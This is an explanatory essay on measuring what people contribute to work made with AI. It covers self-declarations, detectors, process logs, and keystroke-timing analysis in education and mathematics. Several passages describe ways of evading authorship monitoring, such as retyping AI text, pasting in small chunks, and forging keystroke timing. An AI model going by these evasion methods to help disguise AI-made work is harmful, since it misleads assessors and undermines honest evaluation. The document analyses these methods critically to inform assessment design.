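# Measuring what a human contributed when work is produced jointly with an AI

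## Four questions about joint work and how their answers differ

Joint work is any product that a person and an AI system both contributed to, such as an essay, a computer program, a mathematical proof or a business plan. The AI system is usually a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to instructions. Chat assistants and coding agents are built on such models.

People have long drawn conclusions about a person from their work. A teacher marks an essay and infers that the pupil can argue. Readers see a name above a journal article and infer who had the ideas and who will answer for the mistakes. These inferences were sometimes wrong, because a ghostwriter or parent had helped, but they held often enough for schools, employers and courts to rely on them. They fail far more often once a cheap tool can produce the essay. In *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*,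 a review of research and university policy, Ansari (2026) concludes that a mark on such an essay no longer certifies that the student did the thinking.

The natural response is to ask what the human contributed. That runs four questions together:

- Contribution: what share of this particular piece of work came from the person?
- Competence: what can the person do on the next task of the same kind, either unaided (without an AI) or aided (with one)?
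- Uplift: what difference did access to the AI make to what the person achieved?
- Responsibility: who should answer for the result, including its errors?

Which question matters depends on who is asking. A university awarding a degree mostly wants to know about competence, and a prize jury about contribution. A government worried that a chatbot could help someone make a weapon wants to know about uplift. A client who lost money on bad advice wants to know who is responsible, and may not care who wrote which part.

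*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of the word "uplift". Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use it for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) reserved it for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI has applied it to improvements between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. Here it means the change, positive or negative, that access to AI causes in what people achieve, which is close to RAND's sense.

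### An invented example: the analyst's report

In a fictional example, an analyst at an investment firm has to write a report on a company, and a panel of senior colleagues will score it out of 100. Working alone, the analyst would score 50. The AI, given the same brief and no human help, would score 70. The report they produce together scores 80.

The AI therefore added 30 points to what the analyst would have scored alone, and the analyst added 10 to what the AI would have scored alone. A firm should use the 30 when deciding whether to pay for the AI subscription, and the 10 when deciding whether the task still needs an analyst. Whether the analyst and the AI show "synergy" depends on which solo score a researcher takes as the baseline. Neither figure is a share of the report, but game theory has a rule for dividing a joint score between partners, called the Shapley value.

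The report could have been produced in two ways. In one, the analyst notices that customers are paying increasingly late, decides to argue that the company is overstating its sales, and has the AI draft the text. In the other, the AI proposes that thesis after processing the accounts, and the analyst corrects two figures and tidies the prose. The three scores could be identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from them who chose the thesis, which for many purposes is the contribution that matters.

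Competence also differs from the joint score. If the analyst reports on a different company next month, a fair guess is a score near 80 with the same AI and 50 without it. A manager who has seen only the finished report doesn't know what the analyst would score alone or how far the 80 depends on the AI. The analyst's unaided score may also change. Ansari cites a randomised trial of nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics pupils. Those given unguided access to an AI did much better during practice but scored lower on an unaided exam in the same session, so their practice scores were a poor guide to what they had learned.

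High uplift also doesn't mean high competence. Two more people in the example are a senior analyst, who scores 78 alone and 80 with the AI, and a trainee, who scores 20 alone and 72 with it. The trainee has the largest uplift in the firm, 52 points, but is the person the firm would least want working unaided.

Responsibility depends even less on the scores. If the report contains an error and a client loses money, responsibility depends on who signed it, what the contract promised and what the regulator requires. The firm might owe the client the full loss even if the AI wrote every sentence. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, makes the same distinction for peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers. One reviewer reaches an independent judgment and uses an AI to polish the wording. Another submits objections that a model generated and that the reviewer could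 not defend. Both are formally responsible for their reviews, but only the first has a judgment of their own to defend. Ye also cites earlier research on "moral crumple zones", situations in which the nearest human gets the blame despite having had little real control.

In everyday judgment, people tend to let their answer to one of these questions influence their answer to another. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) reports experiments in which observers credited creators with less authorship and less responsibility the more outside help the creators received. The effect did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a person or an AI. The paper itself treats authorship as a position of accountability, which someone can hold without having done the work. The finding is useful as a description of how people assign blame, but it would be a bad rule for the investment firm, since an analyst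 could shed responsibility for a report simply by delegating more of it.

### The finished work and the record of its making

There are two kinds of evidence about a past piece of joint work. The first is the finished work, meaning the text, code or image as submitted. A detector is a classifier that estimates from the text alone whether, or how far, an AI wrote it. The work may also contain a watermark, a statistical pattern that an AI system puts into its output so that someone can recognise it later. The second kind is a record of how the work was made. It may be a declaration by the person, a process log (a time-stamped history such as keystrokes, saved versions or chat transcripts), or a provenance record (signed data attached to a file that states its origin and edits).

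The finished work alone cannot show what the human contributed, because very different processes can produce the same text. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two students. One types every word of an essay, but an AI supplied the central thesis and restructured the key paragraphs. The other dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns of conversation and uses the AI as a typist. An instructor who receives the two essays cannot tell which process produced which, and one who asks only who wrote the words will probably credit the wrong student.

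*Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) describes a more ordinary case. A reviewer reads a paper closely, finds that a proof fails in one case and that a comparison was unfair, and has an AI write up those points. A detector would likely flag the review because most of the wording is the AI's, even though finding the flaws is the part of reviewing that matters. The same goes for a researcher who works out an argument in one language and has an AI translate it into English.

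A better detector would not remove this limit, because the text itself lacks the necessary information. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) encountered the limit in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* when they tried to measure contribution from text alone. People who contributed much and people who contributed little can arrive at the same output, so the researchers stopped trying to estimate the actual contribution and instead estimated the least a person must have supplied for an AI to plausibly produce that text.

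With a chat transcript, an evaluator could tell Kim's two students apart in minutes, but would still have to decide what in it counts. When Kim and colleagues analysed 638 logs of people working with chatbots, the models accounted for only 11–26% of the shaping of goals, but for considerably more of the specific requirements that filled in those goals. Evaluators who care about overall direction would therefore calculate a different human share from those who care about detail, even with the same transcript.

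The people who did the work also disagree about this. Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026), in *Who Shaped What?*, had 20 participants edit photographs with an AI tool that logged suggestions, requests and revisions for each region of the image. Two participants each went through many rounds of edits with the AI on a stretch of street or road. One felt they had done "the heavy lifting" and took credit for the result. The other gave up in frustration, accepted what the AI offered, and credited the AI. The study was too small and its tasks too short to show how common such disagreements are, but one clear case is enough to show that contribution can't be measured just by counting actions.

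Checking a contribution does not change where it came from. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI use in information theory, still counts a key proof step as AI-assisted if an AI supplied it and the human authors then checked it.

Both kinds of evidence concern finished work, so they are weak evidence of competence. In *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?*, which describes a university engineering course that permits AI, Shakiba (2026) points out that even a reliable estimate of the AI's part in a program would not establish whether the student understood the program or could defend its design. An examiner needs a new performance to establish that, either a new task or oral verification, which means questioning a person about submitted work to test whether they understand it and could have made it. Measuring uplift also requires new performances,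 from people working with the AI and from a control group who do the same task without it.

### Validity, false positives and false negatives

A test is valid when it measures what its users claim it measures. In *Validity matters more than cheating*, Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) apply this to education, treating a student's submission as valid evidence if it represents what the student can do. On their view, undeclared AI use is a problem because the submission no longer represents this, whether or not the student meant to deceive anyone. An assignment that depends on students not using AI, but cannot prevent them from doing so, is then badly designed for any high-stakes purpose.

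Whether a score is valid depends on what it is used to show. In the analyst example, the joint score of 80 is valid evidence of the quality of the report the client receives and reasonable evidence of what the analyst can do with that AI, but it is not valid evidence of what the analyst can do alone. Ansari makes the same distinction between secure tasks, which measure unaided ability, and open tasks, which measure the quality of work a student produces with the available tools. Trials of AI assistance have a similar problem, because an AI can make answers longer and more fluent. If graders reward those qualities, scores will rise without any gain in the skill the researchers meant to study.

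A detector's false positives are human-made work that it flags as AI-made, and its false negatives are AI-made work that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of human-made work that it flags. This is easily confused with the share of flagged work that is human-made, which can be much larger.

The share of flagged students who are innocent depends on how common AI essays are, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector that wrongly flags 2% of human essays and misses 20% of AI essays. If an AI wrote 100 of the essays, the detector catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the 900 human essays, so nearly one in five of the 98 flagged students is innocent. If an AI wrote only 20, the same detector catches 16 and wrongly flags about 20 human essays, so more than half of the flagged students are innocent.

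False negatives do less visible harm. Dawson and colleagues note that detection software may give assessors false confidence in every student it did not flag. Other methods also produce both kinds of error. In oral verification, a nervous student who wrote every line may fail, and a fluent student who memorised the AI's explanation may pass. An uplift study can report an effect that does not exist or miss a real one, and missing a real effect could be much worse when the task is dangerous.

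### How a language model assigns probabilities to words

Several of the methods use the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program picks a token at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. If it picks "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.

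Multiplying the probabilities at each step gives the probability of a whole passage. For "all the" it is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The product for a full page is extremely small, so researchers use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. In base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, and "all" has about 1.2 bits while the less likely "that" has about 3.6. Adding up the surprisals of all the tokens and dividing by the number of tokens gives an average that researchers can compare across texts of different lengths. A low average means the text was easy for the model to predict.

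Some detectors treat low surprisal as a sign of machine writing. Some watermarks tilt the choice among likely words in a pattern that the system's owner can check for later. Certain measures of contribution compare a text's surprisal with and without the person's instructions in the model's input, and the drop is meant to reflect what the instructions supplied. All of these methods are limited because a sentence has the same probability whoever wrote it, given the same model and the same preceding text. An essay full of stock phrases will therefore look predictable whether a chatbot or a student wrote it.

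### Which methods can answer which question

| Question | Methods that can help answer it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution: what share of this work came from the person? | Declarations; process logs and the measures calculated from them; for the narrower question of whether an AI was involved, watermarks, detectors and provenance records | Whether the person understands the work or could do it again |
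| Competence: what can the person do next time? | Unaided tests, aided tests on new tasks, oral verification | Who did what in work already submitted |
| Uplift: what difference did the AI make? | Comparison of people given the AI with a control group | How any single piece of work came about |
| Responsibility: who answers for the result? | Laws, contracts, institutional rules and signatures, with declarations, logs and oral verification as supporting evidence | How much the responsible person actually did |

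## Asking people what they and the AI each did

The easiest way to find out what someone contributed to joint work is to ask them. In a declaration, contributors state what they did and what the AI did, usually when they hand the work in. A declaration takes minutes to fill in and can cover things that leave no trace in the finished text, such as who thought of the thesis. But it is informative only if the form offers meaningful answers and contributors know the true answer and are willing to give it.

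### Yes/no questions, scales and statements by component

The simplest form has one question, "Did you use AI?" In the analyst example, an analyst who chose the thesis and one who only corrected two figures would both tick "yes", as would a colleague who used a chatbot to fix commas. A "yes" becomes less informative as AI use becomes more common.

A graded scale gives more detail. A scale for essays might start at no AI, pass through grammar correction and back-and-forth drafting, and end at text generated from a prompt. A teacher can then allow the lower levels and forbid the higher ones. But a single scale has to rank very different ways of working. It could place Kim's student who used the AI as a typist higher than the one who took the thesis from it.

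Scales for research also assign different levels to the same project, so a declaration of "level 4" means little unless it names the scale. Suppose a researcher brings a well-posed question and a plan, an AI agent runs the experiments and writes up the results, and the researcher checks them before publishing. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted mathematics and machine learning, would call this level 4, "AI as Research Associate", the top of its scale. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), whose scale runs from L0 to L4, would put it at about L2, because a human still decides whether to accept the results. On the six-level scale in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), it fits best at level 3, where a system selects and runs experiments within a question that someone else has set.

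A high level of autonomy also doesn't make a result important, since an AI can solve a trivial problem entirely alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends reporting autonomy separately from reliability and scientific significance. Google DeepMind's scheme for mathematics, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars, similarly rates autonomy and novelty on separate scales. It has three bands of autonomy: primarily human with secondary AI input, human–AI collaboration, and essentially autonomous. DeepMind also proposes "human-AI interaction cards", which document what the people and the AI did to reach a result.

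The third kind of form asks contributors to describe each component of the work instead of assigning a single level to the whole. This suits mathematics well because a proof can be divided into lemmas (intermediate results), constructions and calculations, which can have different origins.

### Keeping origin apart from verification

Chao Tian and Krishna Narayanan propose a form of this kind for information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, in *From Formulation to Articulation*. It has five codes:

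| Code | What it records | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| F | Who formulated the problem | F-0 humans; F-1 humans, with an AI changing the direction; F-2 an AI |
| S | How the AI worked on the solution | S-0 direct prompt; S-1 sustained exchange with researchers; S-2 automated search or agents |
| A | Who or what checked the reasoning | A-0 no complete check; A-1 authors or collaborators; A-2 independent expert; A-3 proof assistant |
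| N | How rigorous any necessary calculations are | N-0 none needed; N-1 ordinary numerical evidence; N-2 rigorous certificate; N-3 certificate rerun independently or checked formally |
| T | Who wrote the explanation | T-0 mainly an AI; T-1 authors revising AI text; T-2 mainly humans |

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, such as Lean.

Level A-1 requires that the authors, or qualified collaborators who helped develop the argument, have checked or reconstructed the complete chain of reasoning. A paper does not meet this level if the authors only accept responsibility for it, or if they check everything except one lemma that came from an AI. Readers of a traditional paper could usually assume A-1 because the authors had devised the proof themselves, but when an AI may have written the proof, the authors need to say what they checked.

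Tian and Narayanan give A-1 to two papers by a mathematician named Tan, who used AI systems to explore proof strategies and refine lemmas. Tan stated in each paper that he had independently verified every statement and proof. Papailiopoulos had a group of AI agents develop a proof about a noisy communication channel and audit one another's work, then said publicly that he did not fully understand it. Tian and Narayanan infer A-0 for that proof as first released. Its calculations have rigorous certificates, but these cannot establish that the calculations imply the theorem.

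They graded 24 results from public accounts. Humans had formulated the problem in every case. The accounts gave too little detail to assign an S level to 11 results and an A level to nine. The sample was illustrative rather than random, but it suggests that researchers who write a disclosure in their own words often leave out what a reader most needs to know. Fixed questions would at least show what was missing.

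The proposal rejects a percentage split between human and machine. Time spent, words written, proof steps and originality would all give different percentages. The contributions also depend on each other, since the AI may find its lemma only because a human simplified the problem. Even a short lemma may deserve prominent disclosure if it removed the main obstacle. A single label for a whole paper can also mislead. In a paper by Mahdavifar and Beirami, AI systems produced the proof of the main theorem under the authors' high-level direction, while the authors chose the constructions and questions for an extension of it. "AI-proved" would be a fair label for the main theorem, but it would describe the extension poorly.

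### Three accounts from autumn 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. By his account, he steered the work towards a setting that resembled a simpler problem where two of the key ideas already fitted together, and Claude then supplied much of the technical argument. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His description sounds like S-1, a sustained exchange. The account is unusually candid, but it came partly from the AI. Claude compiled his dated timeline of the main ideas, and he warned that where Claude was the expert, he was partly paraphrasing an AI summary.

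Readers can confirm that the proof is correct without relying on that account. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files of the Lean proof and running it through two independently written checkers, which found no errors. That supports A-3 but not A-1, because Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. The human-readable explanation was also unfinished. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

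OpenAI's account of its own results allows for much less human contribution. In October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Tian and Narayanan graded two of the manuscripts. Both get F-0, because the conjectures came from humans, and T-0, because OpenAI described no substantial human rewriting. One has a Lean proof of its main result and gets A-3. The other gets no A level, and neither gets an S level. The number of prompts describes the human's input but doesn't show whether the model then answered in one pass or ran a long automated search.

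In the third account, how much the human contributed depends on what "guidance" means. On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of class groups. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents called Cogentic produced the initial discovery and the later advances under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The use of agents points to S-2, and DeepMind had the main theorems checked in Lean, which points to A-3. But "guidance" could mean that Pagano picked the problem and encouraged the agents to continue, or that he recognised which of twenty approaches would work. On DeepMind's scale, the first would be close to "essentially autonomous" and the second a collaboration. To tell which it was, a reader would need to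 know which steps Pagano suggested and which he ruled out.

### Whether people remember what they did

All of these forms rely on contributors knowing what they contributed. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested this with 184 adults in the US and UK. Each participant came up with five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote one sentence about each idea. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in all four combinations. About a week later they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones, and said whether each idea and each sentence had been their own work or made with AI support. Fewer than 10% had guessed that a memory test was coming.

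| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The second row is worrying because participants were right only 37.7% of the time, while guessing between two answers would be right about half the time. They usually remembered the AI's idea as their own once they had written the sentence about it. Psychologists explain such errors by the cues people use to work out where a memory came from, such as how familiar it feels or how easily it comes to mind. Writing about an idea plausibly strengthens those cues. When the AI had written the sentence, participants often made the opposite error and failed to claim ideas that had been theirs.

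In the two mixed conditions, participants rated their certainty about the source of the idea at about 80 out of 100, and were about as certain when wrong as when right. At the end, they overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Users of CoTrace, a tool for tracing contributions through chat logs, also misjudged their own contributions.

The tasks were small and artificial. Participants in the AI condition had to paste from the chatbot and could only delete words from what they pasted. Few people care much about an idea they had for an online study, whereas someone who spent a year on a thesis probably remembers where its central argument came from. But they would also have made thousands of smaller choices, and declarations are most needed for mixed workflows, where participants' memory was worst.

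People's sense of authorship right after writing may be more informative. In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 people each had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words with a chatbot. Before each new prompt, they rated on a seven-point scale how confident they were that they could finish the task alone and how much they trusted the AI. On average, confidence fell by 0.115 points per turn and trust rose by 0.111.

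The researchers then measured how much of the AI's wording and meaning ended up in each essay, and asked the writers how much they felt like its author. The 83 people whose confidence had fallen by two points or more used more of the AI's material and felt less like authors than the 171 whose confidence stayed stable. This link between overlap and felt authorship is mildly encouraging for declarations made on the day, but Park and colleagues compared groups and did not ask anyone to declare which ideas or passages were theirs. Measuring overlap with the AI's text would also miss the contribution of a writer who had dictated the argument to the AI.

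### Honest mistakes and concealment

The participants in the memory experiment had nothing to gain from claiming an idea, so their wrong answers were probably honest. Forgetting doesn't explain an earlier finding by Draxler and colleagues, the "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people who did not feel that they owned an AI-generated text still named themselves as its author. Some may have been hiding the AI's role, while others may have seen the chatbot as a tool that needs no credit, like a spellchecker. The study predates the current generation of models, and norms about disclosure have been changing since, so it is now mainly useful for showing that the authorship people declare can differ from the ownership they feel.

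Incentives can widen this gap. *What Makes Creation Human?* found that creators get less credit when they have outside help, which gives them a reason not to declare it. If a student who ticks "yes" invites suspicion and nobody can check a "no", every student's safest answer is "no", and the form no longer distinguishes students who used AI from those who didn't. Tian and Narayanan similarly worry that researchers may be unwilling to disclose that an AI came up with their research question.

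AI companies have a reason to err in the opposite direction, because a proof that a model found alone is a better advertisement than one that needed an expert's help. Both Alpöge and Pagano work for the companies whose systems they used. This isn't evidence that either account is wrong, and Alpöge's describes his own part in detail. But the likely direction of bias in a declaration depends on who benefits from it.

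Heavy penalties for false declarations don't solve the problem either. Many participants in the memory experiment would have signed a false statement about their ideas in good faith. A university that punished every false statement would punish some students for honest mistakes, and a student who had lied could plausibly claim to have forgotten. Penalties make more sense when there is a record to compare the declaration with, and when disclosing permitted AI use doesn't hurt the student.

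### What to ask and when

A good form asks about specific parts of the work and about checking, and avoids percentages:

- Who proposed the question, thesis or design, and what had the AI been told by then?
- Which decisive parts (an argument, a lemma, a function in a program) came from the AI?
- How did you use it: a single prompt, a long exchange, or agents working on their own?
- Which parts did you check completely, how, and which did you not check?
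- Who wrote the final text?

The fourth question should ask contributors to describe the checks, because people can sincerely accept responsibility in general terms for a proof that nobody has read. Journals and courts sometimes require these details months after the work, far too late for reliable answers about ideas. Contributors should instead write a line or two at the end of each working session, or whenever a decisive part enters the draft, and assemble the declaration from those notes. Zindulka and colleagues tested only one delay, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost in the first day. The form should also accept "I don't remember", since people forced to choose will often guess and feel sure of the guess.

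## Recording the work while it is being done

A process log is a time-stamped record that software or the author makes during the work. It doesn't depend on memory, so it avoids the errors that Zindulka and colleagues found when they asked people a week later which ideas had been theirs. But a log only lists events, such as a paste, a deleted sentence or a prompt, and someone still has to work out from them what the person contributed.

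### What a log contains and how to read it

| Record | Contents | Where software collects it |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes | Key presses, deletions and cursor movements, timed in milliseconds | The editor or a browser extension |
| Pastes | Text that arrives in one piece, sometimes with its source | The editor, with access to the clipboard |
| Versions | Copies of the draft at intervals or at each handover | The editor, cloud storage, or a version-control program such as Git |
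| Conversation | The person's prompts and the AI's replies | The AI provider, or an assistant built into the editor |
| Tool calls | Commands an AI agent ran, and files it opened or changed | The agent program or its provider |

Usually no single program records the whole process. A text editor can record that 400 words were pasted in at once, but not the hour of conversation with an AI that led to them. The AI provider has that conversation, but no record of what the person did with the reply.

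A reviewer can start by checking in the log how many sessions there were, how long they lasted and how the draft grew. Where the draft suddenly got longer, the reviewer should check what was added and whether the author later changed it. Finally, the reviewer should trace the decisive parts back to where they first appeared. In the analyst example, this means finding the first mention of late-paying customers and checking whether it was in the analyst's prompt or the AI's reply.

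A useful log needs no special software. In *Who wrote this?*, Zach, an accounting professor, describes writing an article with Claude. He saved a numbered copy each time the draft passed between them, 26 in all after the first rough draft, and kept the whole conversation. He dictated nearly everything and left instructions in capitals inside the draft. One of them, "THESE LETTERS DO NOT SAY CEO", led Claude to check the job titles of everyone the article quoted and to replace two more people whose letters didn't support their titles.

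Claude typed about three quarters of the final words, but Zach and Claude attributed 87% of the 83 substantive changes between versions to humans, nearly all of them to Zach. The 87% figure deserves some caution because Zach and Claude were assessing their own contributions, and because it covers only changes to a first draft that Claude wrote. Zach published the method and kept the versions, so someone else could repeat the count.

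### Grammarly Authorship and Turnitin Clarity

Grammarly, the writing-software company, offers a logging tool that runs inside Google Docs and Microsoft Word once the writer switches it on. According to Grammarly's *About Authorship*, the tool distinguishes text that a human typed, text copied from a source, and text of unknown origin. If the writer grants access to the clipboard, it can attribute a paste to a particular website or to a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Otherwise it labels every paste as coming from an unknown source. The tool produces a report that colours the text by category and includes a replay of the typing and editing. Grammarly says writers generated over 3 million of these reports during a six-month trial.

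According to the documentation, the tool can miss very fast typing, pastes from applications where it doesn't run, and chatbots not yet on Grammarly's list. It also keeps its data on one device, so if a student starts an essay on a library computer and finishes it at home, everything from the library will be labeled "Unknown".

Labels also depend on the company's definitions. In November 2025, Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) criticised the reports for putting text rewritten by Grammarly's own AI under "Typed by a Human". Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) describes how the company then moved this text to the "Copied from a Source" category, under the heading "AI-Generated or Rephrased with AI", so the same essay could have appeared human-written in November and partly AI-made in December.

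Clarity, made by Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-checking software to schools and universities, is more controlled because students have to write in its web-based editor. According to Turnitin's *Introduction to the Clarity Assignment*, instructors can view the process from the first keystroke to submission. The playback highlights new text in green and underlines text pasted from outside in purple. If the instructor has enabled the built-in AI assistant, the report includes the full chat.

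Clarity can identify text from its own assistant directly. For other pastes, it searches Turnitin's databases for a source and, if the institution has bought the add-on, runs an AI detector on blocks of 300 words or more. An "AI" label on such a paste is therefore an estimate based on its wording and may be a false positive. Turnitin also raises a flag when pasted words make up more than 50% of the final text, or more than 40% of all the words added during drafting. A student who drafted the whole essay in another program without AI and pasted it in would trigger both flags.

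### Composing and copying out

Someone who knows the editor records pastes can read the AI's text from a phone and type it in. Researchers study the timing of keystrokes to catch this.

People composing text alternate between planning, writing and revising. They tend to pause for one to five seconds before a new sentence or a difficult construction, then type a burst of words, often about a clause long. They also move the cursor back to change earlier passages. People copying a finished text have little to plan, so their speed depends mostly on how well they type. They type in long runs with short pauses and make few revisions, mostly to fix typing errors.

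These differences can be large. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) reports that Crossley and colleagues (2024) distinguished composed essays from copied ones with 99% accuracy. But people who copy a text at a researcher's request have no reason to disguise the copying.

In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) reports a weaker result under harder conditions. Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, used seven features of keystroke timing to separate genuine writing from plain copying and from three kinds of faked timing. In data from 4,971 writers, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.83, meaning that it would correctly rank a random pair of genuine and faked sessions 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That might be good enough to decide which essays deserve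 a second look, but far too weak to support an accusation.

Condrey also proposes measuring whether writers pause longer before harder words, with surprisal as one possible measure of difficulty. The correlation between difficulty and pause length is about 0.35–0.55 when people compose text and below 0.15 when they copy it. Those figures come from different datasets, so some of the gap may reflect different people and tasks.

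Davalos and Zhang studied text that people pasted in or accepted from an AI. Their main source was CoAuthor, a 2022 collection of 1,447 sessions in which 63 writers could accept suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. They added records of programmers working with an AI, and 5.1 million keystrokes from a programming course in 2019, before such tools were common. In the writing sessions, an AI insertion was typically 68 characters long, while the same writer's bursts of typing averaged 36. The two ranges of lengths overlapped a good deal, and ordinary collaboration was hard to tell from nearly unaided work.

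Wholesale delegation was much easier to detect. No public dataset contained it, so Davalos and Zhang simulated 400 writing sessions in which one to three large pastes supplied 90–98% of the document, followed by light editing. Their classifier caught nearly all of these and mistook one of 1,447 real writing sessions and one of 219 real programming records for delegation. Even a simple rule that flagged any burst longer than 511 characters caught 97% of the simulated cases and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the real ones.

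The method would probably make more errors in practice than these rates suggest. The real sessions were short experimental tasks in a special editor, so participants had little reason to write offline or paste in an old draft, as students often do. The simulated cheating was also undisguised. When Davalos and Zhang simulated pasting in smaller chunks, detection fell to 82.5%, and they acknowledge that text retyped at a natural pace would evade a method based on timing alone.

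A writer who accepts AI text a sentence at a time also looks like any other collaborator. In the CoAuthor sessions, 93% of the AI-written characters remained in the final document. Programmers kept only 14% of accepted code suggestions intact, perhaps because running the code exposed its faults. Many small, unedited acceptances in a log are therefore a reason to ask how carefully the writer read them, but the log can't show this, since some suggestions are good enough to keep.

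### Showing the history to readers

A teacher marking thirty essays has no time to read thirty raw logs. *DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shows how a text was written on the finished text itself, using marks that imitate work on paper. Masking tape covers passages the AI generated, and looks crumpled where the writer cut words from them. Smudges mark text the AI reworded. A trace of glue shows where the writer removed an AI passage, and clicking on some eraser crumbs brings up the prompt.

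To test it, Siddiqui and colleagues gave 70 people, recruited from jobs such as teaching and journalism, a 600-word essay written with ChatGPT. Half saw the marks, and the rest saw the AI's sentences highlighted beside the chat log. On seven questions about the essay and how the writer had worked with the AI, the group with the marks averaged 4.29 right answers and the group with the chat log averaged 2.86. Even the group with the marks got nearly two in five questions wrong. The group with the chat log rated its confidence at 5.27 out of 7, not far below the other group's 5.81, so readers can evidently misread a conversation in front of them and still feel fairly sure of themselves.

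How much history readers want depends on their job. In an earlier study with 21 readers, Siddiqui and colleagues found that teachers liked the detail because it showed where a pupil was struggling, although all of them taught small classes in private schools. Academic reviewers mostly saw it as extra work. One cared only about "AI in the idea phase", the phase a log is most likely to miss.

Sahni and colleagues built a photo editor called Roop that draws a heat map over the finished image. A region is warmer the more the person chatted about it, previewed alternatives or responded to suggestions, and warmest if they painted over it and typed an instruction. The 20 participants edited one photo on their own initiative and another with the AI suggesting edits. Fourteen rated their creative role lower when the AI made suggestions, and the median rating fell from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale.

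Before they saw the heat map, participants marked which parts of the AI-suggested picture they thought were theirs. Seeing the record then reminded some of them of things they had forgotten. One participant had credited the AI with the buildings, but changed the marking to a shared contribution after seeing their own requests about the buildings. But remembering more didn't always change their judgement. The participant who had given up on the road in frustration remembered another request about it and still credited the AI.

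Another participant had asked for cement and wreckage in the background. They called the map "very spot on of what I touched" but wouldn't claim more credit, because the AI had decided what the wreckage looked like. Eleven of the 20 participants distinguished between asking for something and determining how it appeared. A more precise map wouldn't separate these contributions, since both are in the same part of the picture. The same problem arises in an essay when a student asks for a counterargument and the AI chooses which one.

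### Missing work and false suspicion

The simplest problem with logs is that they miss work done elsewhere. A student can get a thesis from a chatbot on a phone, then write the essay in a monitored editor, pausing and revising as writers normally do. The log would accurately record the student's writing but miss that the AI made the most important decision, the choice of thesis. Logs can also mislead when nobody is hiding anything. Someone who works out an argument on a walk leaves no keystrokes for it, and someone who types up their own handwritten draft will look as if they were copying someone else's work.

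Software can also simulate typing. In earlier work, Condrey used forged timing to evade five classifiers of the kind that identify people by their typing, succeeding at least 99.8% of the time. Condrey argues that composition is harder to fake than typing, because the pauses have to fit the difficulty of the text as well as the typist's habits. This is plausible for existing forgeries, but I would be surprised if it stayed true for long, and universities shouldn't base an examination system on it.

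Other innocent people look suspicious too. Dictated text arrives in blocks, without the usual keystrokes. DraftMarks treats text pasted from other applications, and any text it can't match to keystrokes, as AI-generated, so it could credit Zach's dictation to the AI. Condrey lists many others whose timing may mislead a classifier, including people with motor impairments, second-language writers, children, and users of screen readers or eye-gaze keyboards. Condrey also cites research on large writing assessments that found negligible differences in error rates between demographic groups. That is encouraging, but an average over a large group can hide a serious problem for the few candidates who use unusual equipment.

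A log is better suited to defending someone than to accusing them. A student whom a detector has wrongly flagged can show three weeks of drafts and a sensible set of prompts, which would be tedious to fake. A missing log is much weaker evidence of guilt, because people lose files, change computers and write on paper.

### Privacy and surveillance

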